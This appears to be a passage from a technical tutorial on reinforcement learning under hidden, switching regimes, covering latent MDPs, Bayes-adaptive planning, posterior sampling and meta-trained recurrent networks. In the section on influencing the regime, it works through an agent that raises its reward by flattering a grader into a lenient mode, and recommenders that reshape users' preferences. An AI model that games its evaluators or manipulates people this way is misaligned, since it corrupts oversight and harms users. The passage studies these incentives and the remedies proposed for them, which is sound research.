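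The right weight for a tag also depends on how reliable it is in deployment. If the tag was right 90% of the time in training but is right only 60% of the time in deployment, its true weight is 1.5 to 1, and a single failure should outweigh it. An agent that still used the old weight would persist for one answer too many. The agent can't tell from the tag itself that its reliability has changed, and could find out only by comparing many tags with later evidence.

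### When no cue can help

If the evidence is equally likely under every regime, the first step of the update does not change the belief. In the grader example without scores, only the switching step changes the belief, which drifts to 0.5 from any starting value.

Sometimes the regimes differ only in how they reward actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a short answer earns 1 with probability 0.5 in both regimes, while a long answer earns 1 with probability 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other. An agent that always writes short answers never learns which regime it is in. It could get strong evidence by writing a long answer, so it has to decide whether that information is worth the risk of a lower reward.

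An agent can fail to tell regimes apart without losing reward. If two regimes last for the whole episode and produce the same probabilities of states and rewards under every policy, each policy earns the same expected reward in both, so knowing the regime would not help. The failure matters when the regimes differ in what they reward but the agent does not see the reward.

Evidence may also accumulate too slowly for the agent to identify the regime in time. In the latent version of the grader example, each score indicates the correct preference with probability 0.8, and a majority vote over nine scores is wrong about 2% of the time. If the two success probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same accuracy would require about 100 scores. A conversation of 20 answers would then usually end before the agent was sure of the regime.

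Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, work out how long an episode must be in general. They assume that any two regimes differ by at least δ, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of next states, for every state and action. (A designer can cover random rewards by adding the latest reward to the state.) With M regimes, the history identifies the regime with an error of at most ε after roughly

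log(M/ε) / δ²

steps. Halving the difference between the regimes therefore makes the required episode four times as long. An earlier guarantee by Kwon and colleagues needed a length that grew as 1/δ⁴.

Chen and colleagues prove that if episodes are much shorter than this length, no algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy for every such problem from a polynomial number of samples. Their own algorithm succeeds when episodes are only slightly longer than it.

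### Learning unknown regimes

So far the agent has known how each regime behaves. Learning this from experience is a circular problem, because the agent needs to know which regime each experience came from to learn what the regimes reward, and it needs to know what they reward to sort the experience. Baum-Welch handles this by alternating between the two steps, but it does not guarantee a good answer or provide an estimate of how much data is enough.

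For latent MDPs, the worst case is very bad. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that some latent MDPs require at least on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes before an agent can find a policy within ε of the best. With 20 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and ε, the expression is 2,500 for two regimes, about 390,000 for four and about 600 million for eight.

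The proof uses a problem that resembles a combination lock. In one regime, a particular sequence of M actions earns a reward of 1. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and doesn't reveal which of its actions were right. In an ordinary MDP, the agent could see its progress and learn the combination one action at a time. Here the mixture of regimes hides this progress, so the agent has to try whole sequences. The problem is hard even though every state transition is deterministic.

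The bound is exponential in the number of regimes but not in the length of the episode. For several years nobody had an algorithm that matched it without further assumptions, and general methods needed a number of episodes that grew as A^H, where H is now the number of steps in an episode. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) closed most of this gap. When the number of regimes M is fixed and episodes are longer than 2M steps, its algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in S and A, with an exponent that grows with M.

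The algorithm keeps a set of all the models that plausibly explain the data. It looks for a policy for which two of these models make different predictions, collects episodes with variants of that policy, and discards the models that fit badly. It stops when the remaining models don't make substantially different predictions for any policy. Any of them is then good enough to plan with, even if it describes the individual regimes wrongly. The result covers how much data the algorithm needs but not its computing time, and searching through every plausible model and policy may be infeasible.

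### When only the rewards differ

*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* shows that learning is easier only to a limited extent when all regimes share the same dynamics. Its algorithm needs about (SA)^d / ε² episodes, where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and H, apart from factors that depend on the episode length and the number of possible rewards. The paper also proves that for some problems the number of episodes required is SA raised to a power that grows at least as fast as √M, so learning is still impractical when there are many regimes.

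The exponent comes from the number of rewards the agent must consider jointly. Pairs are enough for two equally likely regimes, but in general, with M regimes, the agent needs to know how often each combination of up to 2M − 1 rewards occurs within one episode. For three regimes, this means groups of up to five, and the number of possible groups grows as (SA)⁵. If each regime's rewards are deterministic, the required group size grows only with the logarithm of M.

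When the agent can't measure some of these correlations, several sets of regimes may fit the data. The algorithm then picks any set that reproduces the correlations it measured. The paper proves that this is enough for near-optimal behaviour, because a correlation that no policy can encounter doesn't affect any policy's reward.

Problems without states are easier still, because the agent does not have to reach informative states. In *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) study bandits whose hidden regime lasts for one episode. They prove that the number of episodes needed for learning grows only polynomially with the number of actions, plus a term exponential in the smaller of M and H. When there are few regimes, the rewards for a small set of well-chosen actions are enough to predict the rest. The regimes themselves can be recovered if an episode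 has at least 2M − 1 steps, which means three answers for two graders. In shorter episodes the regimes may remain ambiguous, but again the agent can learn to act well.

These are worst-case bounds, and an easy problem may need far less data. In the hidden-mode grader example with randomly chosen lengths, the scores of neighbouring answers have a covariance of 0.081 if the lengths match and −0.081 if they differ. If the scores were unrelated, an estimate of this covariance from n pairs would have a standard error of 0.25/√n. About 90 answers are therefore enough to put the covariance three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that something hidden persists. Estimating h and the reward table would take more answers, but the example has nothing like a combination lock in it.

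In their bandit experiments, Kwon and colleagues fitted the regimes by maximum likelihood, using a standard alternating procedure like Baum-Welch. The resulting policies did considerably better than guaranteed.

### Labels in hindsight

The circular problem disappears if someone reveals the regime after each episode. The agent can then group its experiences by regime and estimate each regime's rewards separately. It still has to infer the current regime while acting, because it isn't told the regime until the episode ends.

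Researchers usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy for an agent that knows how the regimes behave but not which one is active. If the agent is told after each episode which regime was active, the 2021 algorithm of Kwon and colleagues has regret that grows as √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Regret depends on the number of regimes, M, only through a factor of √M. The algorithm does not require the regimes to be easy to tell apart, but it does assume access to a good planning method.

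They also tested the value of labels on random problems with 7 regimes, 15 states, 3 actions and episodes of 30 steps. With labels, the algorithm converged to the optimal policy. Without labels, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy when it started from a random guess at the regimes, but it did as well as with labels when it started from a good initial model. A modest number of labelled episodes might therefore be enough to give a learner a good initial model, from which it could continue without labels, although the experiment did not test this directly.

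Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, tightened the guarantee. When the total reward in an episode is at most 1, their regret bound depends only logarithmically on the episode's length. They also proved a lower bound that contains the same √M, so additional regimes unavoidably increase regret even with labels. However, M now appears under a square root, whereas without labels it was an exponent.

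### Hints before acting

A hint that arrives before the episode looks more useful than a label that arrives after it, because the agent can act on it. The 2023 work of Kwon and colleagues asks how informative such a hint must be to avoid the exponential cost. Let v and w be any two beliefs about the regime. The condition is that

TV(P(hint | v), P(hint | w)) ≥ (α/2) Σ_m |v(m) − w(m)|

for some α above zero. TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In words, different mixtures of regimes must produce noticeably different mixtures of hints.

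For two regimes and a tag that is right with probability q, α equals 2q − 1. The 90% tag has α = 0.8, and a tag that is right half the time has α = 0. With three regimes, a tag with only two possible values fails the condition however accurate it is, because different beliefs about the regime can give the same probabilities for the two values. To meet the condition, a tag needs at least as many possible values as there are regimes.

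Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, when the condition holds, does not depend exponentially on the number of regimes. However, its regret grows as K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes, rather than as √K. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 units of lost reward instead of 1,000. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general, unless its √K bound includes a factor exponential in the number of regimes.

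The hint may be uninformative exactly when the agent needs help. In one hard example, at least a quarter of episodes come with a hint that leaves many regimes equally likely. To do well in these episodes, the agent needs a long sequence of correct actions, which it can't learn efficiently from these episodes alone. It can learn the sequence in episodes with informative hints, which help it work out which regime produced which result. But an informative hint also points to an action with a high reward, and the agent has to give up that reward to explore.

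To learn the sequence well enough to lose only ε per episode afterwards, the agent needs about 1/ε² exploratory episodes, each of which loses a constant amount of reward. Its total loss over K episodes is then roughly 1/ε² + Kε. This is smallest when ε is near K^(−1/3), which makes both terms grow as K^(2/3).

The slower K^(2/3) rate doesn't mean that hints are harmful, because the two rates compare the agent with different policies. If the agent ignores the hint while acting and uses it only to sort its data later, its regret grows as √K relative to the best policy that also ignores hints. The K^(2/3) bound is relative to the best policy that uses hints, which may earn much more reward.

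### Regimes that switch during learning

All these results for latent MDPs rely on a fixed regime within each episode. If the regime can change at any step, the agent cannot collect a batch of data that it knows came from one regime. For this case, Zhou and colleagues' 2021 study of regime-switching bandits gives an algorithm whose regret over T steps is guaranteed to grow at most as T^(2/3) √log T. Regret here is measured against a policy that knows the rewards and switching probabilities but must infer the regime. An agent that could see the regime would be too strong a standard, because it would avoid the loss that any learner incurs when the regime switches unpredictably.

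Zhou and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, it chooses options at random for a fixed number of steps and estimates the model from correlations among groups of three consecutive outcomes. In the second, it acts on a belief computed with the most favourable model consistent with the data, for a period that lengthens each time. The estimation method can't use data from the second phase, because the actions there depend on earlier rewards. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this separation explains the gap between their bound and the best known lower bound, which grows as √T.

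The guarantee requires that the matrix of switching probabilities be invertible, that the regimes' average rewards be linearly independent, and that every regime have some chance of following every other. The grader example meets all three conditions. It would fail the first if h were 0.5, because the next regime would then be unrelated to the current one and past scores would not help predict it. The second condition fails whenever there are more regimes than options, as with three kinds of grader and only two lengths.

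Zhou and colleagues also ran a small simulation with two regimes and two options. Their algorithm's regret grew roughly as T^(2/3), while the regret of three methods that do not model the hidden regime grew almost in proportion to T. One of the three used only a sliding window of recent rewards. The regimes changed on most steps, so a method that relies on recent averages was unlikely to do well, and the comparison may overstate the full model's advantage.

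*A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) extends this work by proving a regret bound for problems in which the agent also sees relevant information before each choice. Like the earlier result, it assumes that the influence of the starting belief fades exponentially. It gives no matching lower bound, so nobody yet knows whether the rate is the best possible.

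*Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) gives a standard bandit algorithm a summary of recent actions and rewards instead of estimating the full model, sometimes adding the results of deliberately trying several options. In its experiments, this helps when the summaries differ clearly between regimes and are still up to date when the agent acts. It fails when rewards are very noisy, when the regimes produce similar summaries, or when the regime changes while the agent is still trying options.

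## Choosing actions while the regime is uncertain

An agent that is uncertain about the current regime has to weigh both an action's expected immediate reward and what the action will reveal about the regime. The action that looks best now may reveal nothing, while one with a lower immediate reward may identify the regime and so increase later rewards.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The standard approach is for the agent to treat the pair (s, b) as its state, where s is the state of the world and b is the agent's belief about the regime. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this pair a hyper-state. The regime is hidden, but the agent knows both s and b, so the decision process over hyper-states is an ordinary MDP, known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

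Its rewards and transitions are averages over the regimes, weighted by the belief:

r̄(s, b, a) = Σ_m b(m) r_m(s, a)

P(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σ_m b(m) P(s′, r | s, a, m)

Once the agent has seen the next state s′ and the reward r, Bayes' rule turns b into exactly one new belief, b′. The value of a hyper-state, meaning the highest expected total reward from there on, satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

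V(s, b) = max_a [ r̄(s, b, a) + γ Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The first term in the brackets is the reward the agent expects now. The second term includes the value of the better decisions that an informative action makes possible later, so the agent needs no separate bonus for exploring.

A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, stress that such a policy explores only as far as exploring raises the expected reward in the time left. It can never do better than a policy that is given the regime, because it may have to use some steps to identify it.

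Murphy writes the equation for an agent that knows the reward function and is unsure only about the dynamics, so the sum is only over next states. When the regimes differ in their rewards, the sum must also include the reward r, because r is then evidence about the current regime.

The usual citation for the name is Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*, written at the University of Massachusetts, where Duff worked with Andrew Barto. Zintgraf and colleagues trace the idea itself back to a 1956 paper by Richard Bellman on the sequential design of experiments and to work by Martin in 1967. Control engineers studied a similar problem from 1961 as "dual control".

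### From a fixed task to a switching one

The standard Bayes-adaptive MDP assumes that the unknown rewards and dynamics stay the same throughout a task. Zintgraf and colleagues say this distinguishes it from the more general belief MDP, in which the hidden quantity can change over time. A latent MDP fits the standard form because its regime lasts for the whole episode. A hidden-mode MDP doesn't fit, since its regime can change partway through.

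The Bellman equation still holds when the regime can switch. Only the updated belief b′ changes, because computing it now includes the switching step. If the agent is also unsure of the reward table or the switching rate, which are both fixed, its belief can cover them as well as the current regime.

The larger change is in what the agent can achieve. In a fixed task, exploration is an investment that the agent can complete, after which it acts almost as if it had known the task from the start. When the regime keeps switching, the agent never finishes learning. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a version of the equation for the average reward per step. For a problem with a single visible state it is

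ρ + v(b) = max_a [ r̄(b, a) + Σ_r P(r | b, a) v(b′) ]

where ρ is the best achievable average and v(b) is the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting from belief b.

### When greedy choices are optimal

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief and ignores what it might learn. In the grader example, this policy is also Bayes-optimal. Both lengths are equally informative, so the second term of the Bellman equation is the same for both, and they differ only in immediate reward.

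Berry proved a related rule in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* for two options whose unknown success rates are fixed and independent. If choosing an option was optimal and it succeeded, choosing it again is optimal. The greedy agent in the grader example also stays with its choice after every success. It differs from the repeat-or-switch rule only because it sometimes stays after a failure too.

*A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms* (Kim, Cha and Lee, 2002) describes greedy choice between two options as optimal whenever the prior allows only two possible pairs of success rates. This claim is too broad. It holds for the grader example but fails in the next one, which also has two possible pairs.

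### When information costs something

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky action gives 1 in regime A and 0 in regime B. The agent assigns regime A a probability of 0.4, and the regime stays fixed for H steps. A greedy agent chooses the safe action because 0.6 exceeds the risky action's expected reward of 0.4. The safe action reveals nothing about the regime, so the agent's belief never changes and it earns 0.6H in total.

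If the agent tries the risky action once, it expects 0.4 from that step and then knows the regime. For the remaining H − 1 steps it earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.76. The expected total is

0.4 + 0.76(H − 1) = 0.76H − 0.36

which exceeds 0.6H when H is above 2.25. The trial therefore pays from H = 3, where it yields 1.92 against 1.80. At H = 2 it yields only 1.16 against 1.20.

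The trial lowers the first reward by 0.2 and raises the expected reward of each later step by 0.16, because it has a 40% chance of finding an action whose reward is 0.4 higher. This 0.16 is the value of the information per step, the gain from knowing the regime before choosing.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a heuristic from 1999 that adds an estimate of this value to each action's expected long-run reward and chooses the action with the highest sum. The estimate is an upper bound on what one exploratory step can contribute, so the heuristic may explore too readily. In this example, it already chooses the risky action at H = 2.

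### Information that expires

If the regime can switch, with A ending with probability 0.06 at each step and B with probability 0.04, A is still active 40% of the time, in spells averaging about 17 steps. After a failed trial, the agent's belief in A is 0.04 at the next step and 0.26 at the tenth, and it approaches 0.4 as the failure becomes less informative about the current regime. So the agent has to repeat a trial that it would need only once in a fixed regime.

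The best policy takes the risky action for as long as it pays. After a failure it plays safe for nine steps and then tries again:

| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always risky | 0.40 |
| Always safe (the greedy policy) | 0.60 |
| Retry after nine safe steps | 0.68 |
| Observe the regime directly | 0.76 |

At each retry the agent expects to lose 0.34 on that step, because it assigns A a probability of only 0.26. Occasional long runs of successes make up for these losses.

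If spells of regime A are short enough, no trial is worthwhile. Even after a long wait, a trial has a 0.4 probability of occurring in regime A. If a spell of A lasts L steps on average, a trial leads on average to 0.4L steps that each yield 0.4 more reward than the safe action, followed by one failure that yields 0.6 less. The expected gain of 0.16L exceeds the loss of 0.6 only if L is above 3.75. When spells of A are shorter than this on average, the agent should always take the safe action, however uncertain it is about the current regime.

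### Why exact solutions are rare

These calculations are easy because the belief is one number and a single trial reveals the regime. A computer can also handle problems with two known regimes and few states by solving the Bellman equation over a fine grid of beliefs. But if the agent does not know the dynamics and any state can follow any other, the number of reachable hyper-states grows exponentially. According to the survey, it is |S|^t after t steps, where |S| is the number of states, so ten states and ten steps give ten billion hyper-states.

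Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, had already called the general problem intractable. It remains hard in the worst case even when the regimes are known in advance. Hadoux and colleagues note that solving a hidden-mode MDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers widely believe that such problems have no fast general solution. The direct method of Choi and colleagues needs much less computation than a general solver, but it faces the same worst case.

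A planner can avoid most of the work by considering only the futures that can follow from the current hyper-state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, do this by simulation. Each simulation draws one possible environment from the agent's belief and uses it to generate every outcome. The simulated agent isn't told which environment was drawn and chooses its actions based on the simulated history. The algorithm records the average reward that follows each action and runs more simulations along the promising branches.

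Because the simulated agent can learn only from its history, these averages include the value of information. The method is fast because it avoids applying Bayes' rule repeatedly inside the search. Guez and colleagues proved that its choices converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

Hadoux and colleagues apply a similar search to switching regimes. Each simulation draws the current regime and its remaining duration, and the regime can switch partway through. The original algorithm stores its belief as a collection of samples, which can run out in large problems. Replacing the samples with exact probabilities avoided this problem, and the agent reached high rewards sooner in their experiments.

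### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling requires less computation because the agent doesn't plan over beliefs. It draws one hypothesis about its environment from its belief, follows the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true, and later draws again. For each draw, it only has to solve an ordinary MDP. For bandits, the method is called Thompson sampling.

Zintgraf and colleagues compare it with Bayes-optimal search on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and looks for a hidden goal, which may be in any cell except those around the start. The reward is 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps the agent returns to the start, but the goal stays where it is.

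The Bayes-optimal agent systematically searches the cells where the goal might be. From the second episode onwards, it earns as much as an agent that knew the goal's position from the start. An agent using posterior sampling picks one possible cell, walks there by the shortest route and picks another if the goal is not there. It crosses many cells that it has already ruled out and needs about six episodes to reach the same level. Zintgraf and colleagues' agent, a network trained to act on a learned belief, reaches that level by the third episode.

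The gap between the Bayes-optimal agent and posterior sampling would matter more if the goal moved. If the goal jumped to a new cell every five episodes, and the agent knew when, the Bayes-optimal agent would have four good episodes out of every five. An agent using posterior sampling would often not have found the goal before it moved again.

Posterior sampling also never chooses an action that is useful only for its information. The grader example shows this in the version where one grader keeps the same preference for 20 answers, if the agent can also ask which length the grader prefers. Asking takes one step and earns 0.5, at least as much as an uninformed answer earns on average. An agent that asks first loses 0.3 in total compared with one that knew the preference from the start, while the best policy that never asks loses about 0.83. A posterior-sampling agent never asks, because it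 acts as if it were certain of the regime it sampled, and an agent certain of the regime would earn more by writing the preferred length.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, still does well in many problems. The survey reports a proof that in two-option bandits with fixed success rates, it chooses the worse option at most twice as often, on average, as the best possible policy. Guez and colleagues report scores of 377 for posterior sampling and 388 for their search on one standard benchmark.

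Switching regimes weaken the case for Thompson sampling. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) describe a choice between two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but at each step there is a 99% chance that someone secretly replaces it with a new coin drawn with the same odds. One toss of the second coin reveals which way it lands, but that knowledge is almost always useless by the next toss. The best policy always chooses the first coin and earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling chooses the second coin nearly half the time and earns at most 75 cents per step on average.

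The amount of reward lost this way depends on how long the regimes last. In the safe-or-risky example with long-lasting regimes, an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step averages a reward of 0.66, close to the best possible 0.68. If the regime were redrawn at every step, the same agent would still take the risky action 40% of the time and would average 0.52, less than if it never explored.

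Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling as a remedy. The agent draws a plausible sequence of future rewards for every action, estimates each action's present reward as if that future were known, and takes the action with the highest estimate. When an option changes quickly, the agent can infer little about its present reward from its future rewards, so the estimate varies little between draws and the agent has little reason to try it. In the coin example, the second coin's estimate stays near 50 cents and the agent keeps tossing the first. Predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in all their simulations of changing environments. Exact computation is practical only for some problems, and they use an approximation for a more complex class.

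### When the agent can influence the regime

So far, the agent's actions have changed its belief about the regime but not the regime itself. If they can also change the regime, the switching probabilities x_mn depend on the action, as in the extension that Choi and colleagues suggested. An action's value in the Bellman equation then includes the benefit of making a high-reward regime more likely, just as it includes the benefit of the information the action provides.

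Suppose a grader alternates between an easy regime, where each answer earns 0.9, and a strict one, where each earns 0.6. The switching rate is 0.05, and the agent always knows the current regime. The agent spends half its time in each regime and earns an average of 0.75 per answer.

Suppose the agent can also take an action that earns no reward but returns the grader to the easy regime for the next step, as flattery might. The agent answers normally until the grader turns strict, which on average takes 20 steps and earns a reward of 18. It then uses one step to restore the easy regime. Its average reward rises to 18/21, or 0.857 per step.

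The answers are no better than before. If the strict standard applied throughout, this policy would average 0.571, compared with 0.6 for an agent that only answered and left the grader alone. Under the easy standard, the averages would be 0.857 and 0.9. The policy earns more only because it changes which standard applies.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which an action can change both the state and the reward function. They determine whether an agent influences the reward function by comparing how the function evolves under the agent's policy with how it would evolve if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all of its optimal policies influence the reward function.

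They prove that the incentive appears in a broad class of problems with two reward functions, where the change from one to the other is deterministic and irreversible. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will cause the change. The theorem doesn't cover the flattered grader, because it eventually becomes strict again, but the calculation gives the same result.

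An agent may also benefit from making the regime easier to predict, even when no regime gives a higher reward than the others. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

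### Shorter horizons and their limits

One remedy is to make the agent optimise over fewer steps. With the flattered grader, restoring the easy regime loses the agent 0.6 immediately, and the benefit first exceeds this loss after three further steps. An agent that optimises over only three steps, including the current one, would never restore the easy regime.

Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves the agent no incentive to give up reward now for influence that would bring more later. But it can also hide the long-term harm that influence does. A recommender that optimises only the next click may favour clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon would take into account the trust that clickbait destroys.

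Shortening the horizon also discourages exploration. In the fixed safe-or-risky example, an agent that looks fewer than three steps ahead never tries the risky action. A horizon of exactly three steps would let the agent try it and still rule out the flattery, but only because of the numbers in these two examples.

Training may favour longer-term results even when the designer sets a one-step objective. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. They test this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5, but an agent that maximises only its current reward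 should defect.

Ordinary policy-gradient training with a one-step objective almost always produced defection. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied, so large populations often ended up cooperating.

Q-learning with a one-step objective also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without selection among learners. An agent that usually cooperates tends to receive a high reward after cooperating. The algorithm credits the current move for that reward, although the agent's previous cooperation earned it.

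In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to the learner that takes its place. This requires several copies that do not affect one another. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the normal level in most versions of the game, though cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. The method did not work in the news simulation.

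### Changing the objective

Another approach is to stop scoring each step by the reward function active at the time. If every step is scored by the initial reward function instead, the agent gains nothing directly by changing the function, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can still influence the person. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would by then rate every step at −10.

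They compare eight objectives in all. These are the six besides real-time and initial reward:

| Objective | How it scores behaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | By the reward function in force at the end | Gives the agent free rein to shape that function |
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions that would have arisen without the agent | Rules out improving on the natural course, and can still lead to influence |
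| Constrained real-time reward | By the current function, but the agent may not alter how the functions evolve | May leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the current function, one step at a time | Reduces capability, and can still lead to influence |
| Privileged reward | By one function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the agent may still influence people away from it |
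| ParetoUD | By every reachable function, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, also requires that no other permitted policy be better under one reward function and at least as good under all the rest. If inaction means simply answering the questions, ParetoUD rules out flattering the grader, because flattery is worse than inaction by both standards.

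ParetoUD is less useful when the reward functions disagree. In the conspiracy example, Bob's original preferences oppose any showing of the material and his altered preferences favor it, so ParetoUD allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

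## Training a network to infer the regime

An exact planner needs a model of the regimes and a lot of computation at every decision. A trained network needs neither when it acts, because training has already fitted its responses to the histories it is likely to encounter. But the designer has to supply many training tasks, and the network may not learn the policy an exact planner would choose.

### The basic recipe

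The simplest method, which Wang and colleagues used for the switching bandit described earlier, is to train a network on many tasks, giving it its last action and last reward as inputs. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. The memory lasts throughout each task and is cleared before the next one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Duan, Schulman and colleagues described nearly the same method in the same year and called it RL², a name later papers often use for both.

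A network trained this way can learn to give up immediate reward for information. In one test, the network made five choices per episode from eleven options. One option gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1, but the network was not told which was which. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identified the option that gave 5. The eleventh option's reward averaged 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten. The network learned to choose the eleventh option once and then the best option four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the other ten directly would average 11.

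The network can also learn how quickly the regime changes. To test this in the switching bandit, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices, in which an estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. The best-fitting fraction was higher in episodes with frequent jumps. The frozen network was therefore adjusting something like an assumed switching rate from the rewards alone.

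The training tasks act as the network's prior. Networks trained on pairs of options whose success rates added up to 1 did well on new pairs of that kind, because a failure of one option is then evidence for the other. When the two rates were unrelated, these networks did worse than networks trained on unrelated pairs. Most of these bandit results average the best five of 100 training settings, so they are a better guide to what the training method can achieve than to how a first attempt will perform.

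### Why training favours Bayes-adaptive behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the trained network should approximate Bayes' rule, even though the rule is not part of the training procedure.

In the version of the grader example where each conversation has one grader with a fixed preference, 80% of the training conversations that begin with a short answer earning 1 have a grader who prefers short answers. The network never learns which conversations these are. Across the group, a second short answer earns 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a long one with probability 0.32. Bayes' rule gives the same two numbers, so a network that learns how often each answer earns 1 after each history has learned the Bayesian prediction without calculating a belief.

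In general, if θ is the hidden task and x_<t is everything observed before step t, the training data follow

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

where P(θ | x_<t) is the exact belief. The argument does not require θ to be constant. If the grader can switch with probability 0.05 after each answer, the training conversations contain those switches, and the 0.68 becomes 0.66.

The same argument applies to actions as well as predictions. Training maximises the average reward across tasks of a policy that can depend only on the history. A Bayes-adaptive policy maximises the same quantity, so a network that reached the maximum would explore exactly as much as is needed to maximise average reward.

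In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) name two conditions for a network to reach the optimal solution. Some setting of the weights must represent that solution, and training must find that setting. They also prove that a network without memory cannot in general meet the first condition, however large it is, because the belief about the current regime depends on the history.

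The network has to remember more when regimes switch. If the grader never changes, the network needs only a tally of the evidence for each regime. With a switching rate of 0.05, it also needs the order of events. Suppose it writes two short answers and only one earns a reward of 1. The correct belief in regime 1 is 0.54 if the success came second and 0.46 if it came first, so the network should choose a different answer length in each case. Ortega and colleagues note that when few histories are interchangeable, the number of cases a network must learn can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

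They also argue that this kind of learning can happen even if no designer sets up separate tasks. If an agent with limited memory trains on one endless stream of data, its memory must return to some state repeatedly. The stretches between those returns then serve as separate tasks that start from the same memory. An agent trained on one long record of a switching reward might therefore learn to infer the regime without anyone intending it, and the designer would have little control over what it learned to infer.

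### How close trained networks come

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to solve exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a biased coin, and four were two-option bandits. The hidden parameters stayed fixed during each 20-step episode. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact solutions, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

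Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal workings of the recurrent network and the exact agent. For the coin, an exact agent needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a small auxiliary network to translate the recurrent network's memory into the exact agent's statistics. From the translated state, the exact agent produced the same outputs with very little error. Translating the exact agent's statistics into the recurrent network's memory often gave wrong outputs, probably because the recurrent network keeps distinctions that don't matter. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact agent in the same state but may leave the recurrent network in two different states.

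Being able to read a belief off a network's memory does not establish that the network uses that belief. In the bandit tasks, even an untrained network's memory translated well into the exact statistics, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history.

None of those tasks had a regime that switched. Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks could predict sequences in which it did. Their networks read sequences of 256 zeros and ones and gave a probability for each next digit. The probability of a one stayed constant within each segment and jumped to a new random value at the start of the next, with no marker at the boundary. For two of the rules that placed the boundaries, an efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian predictions, so the networks could be compared with a known optimum.

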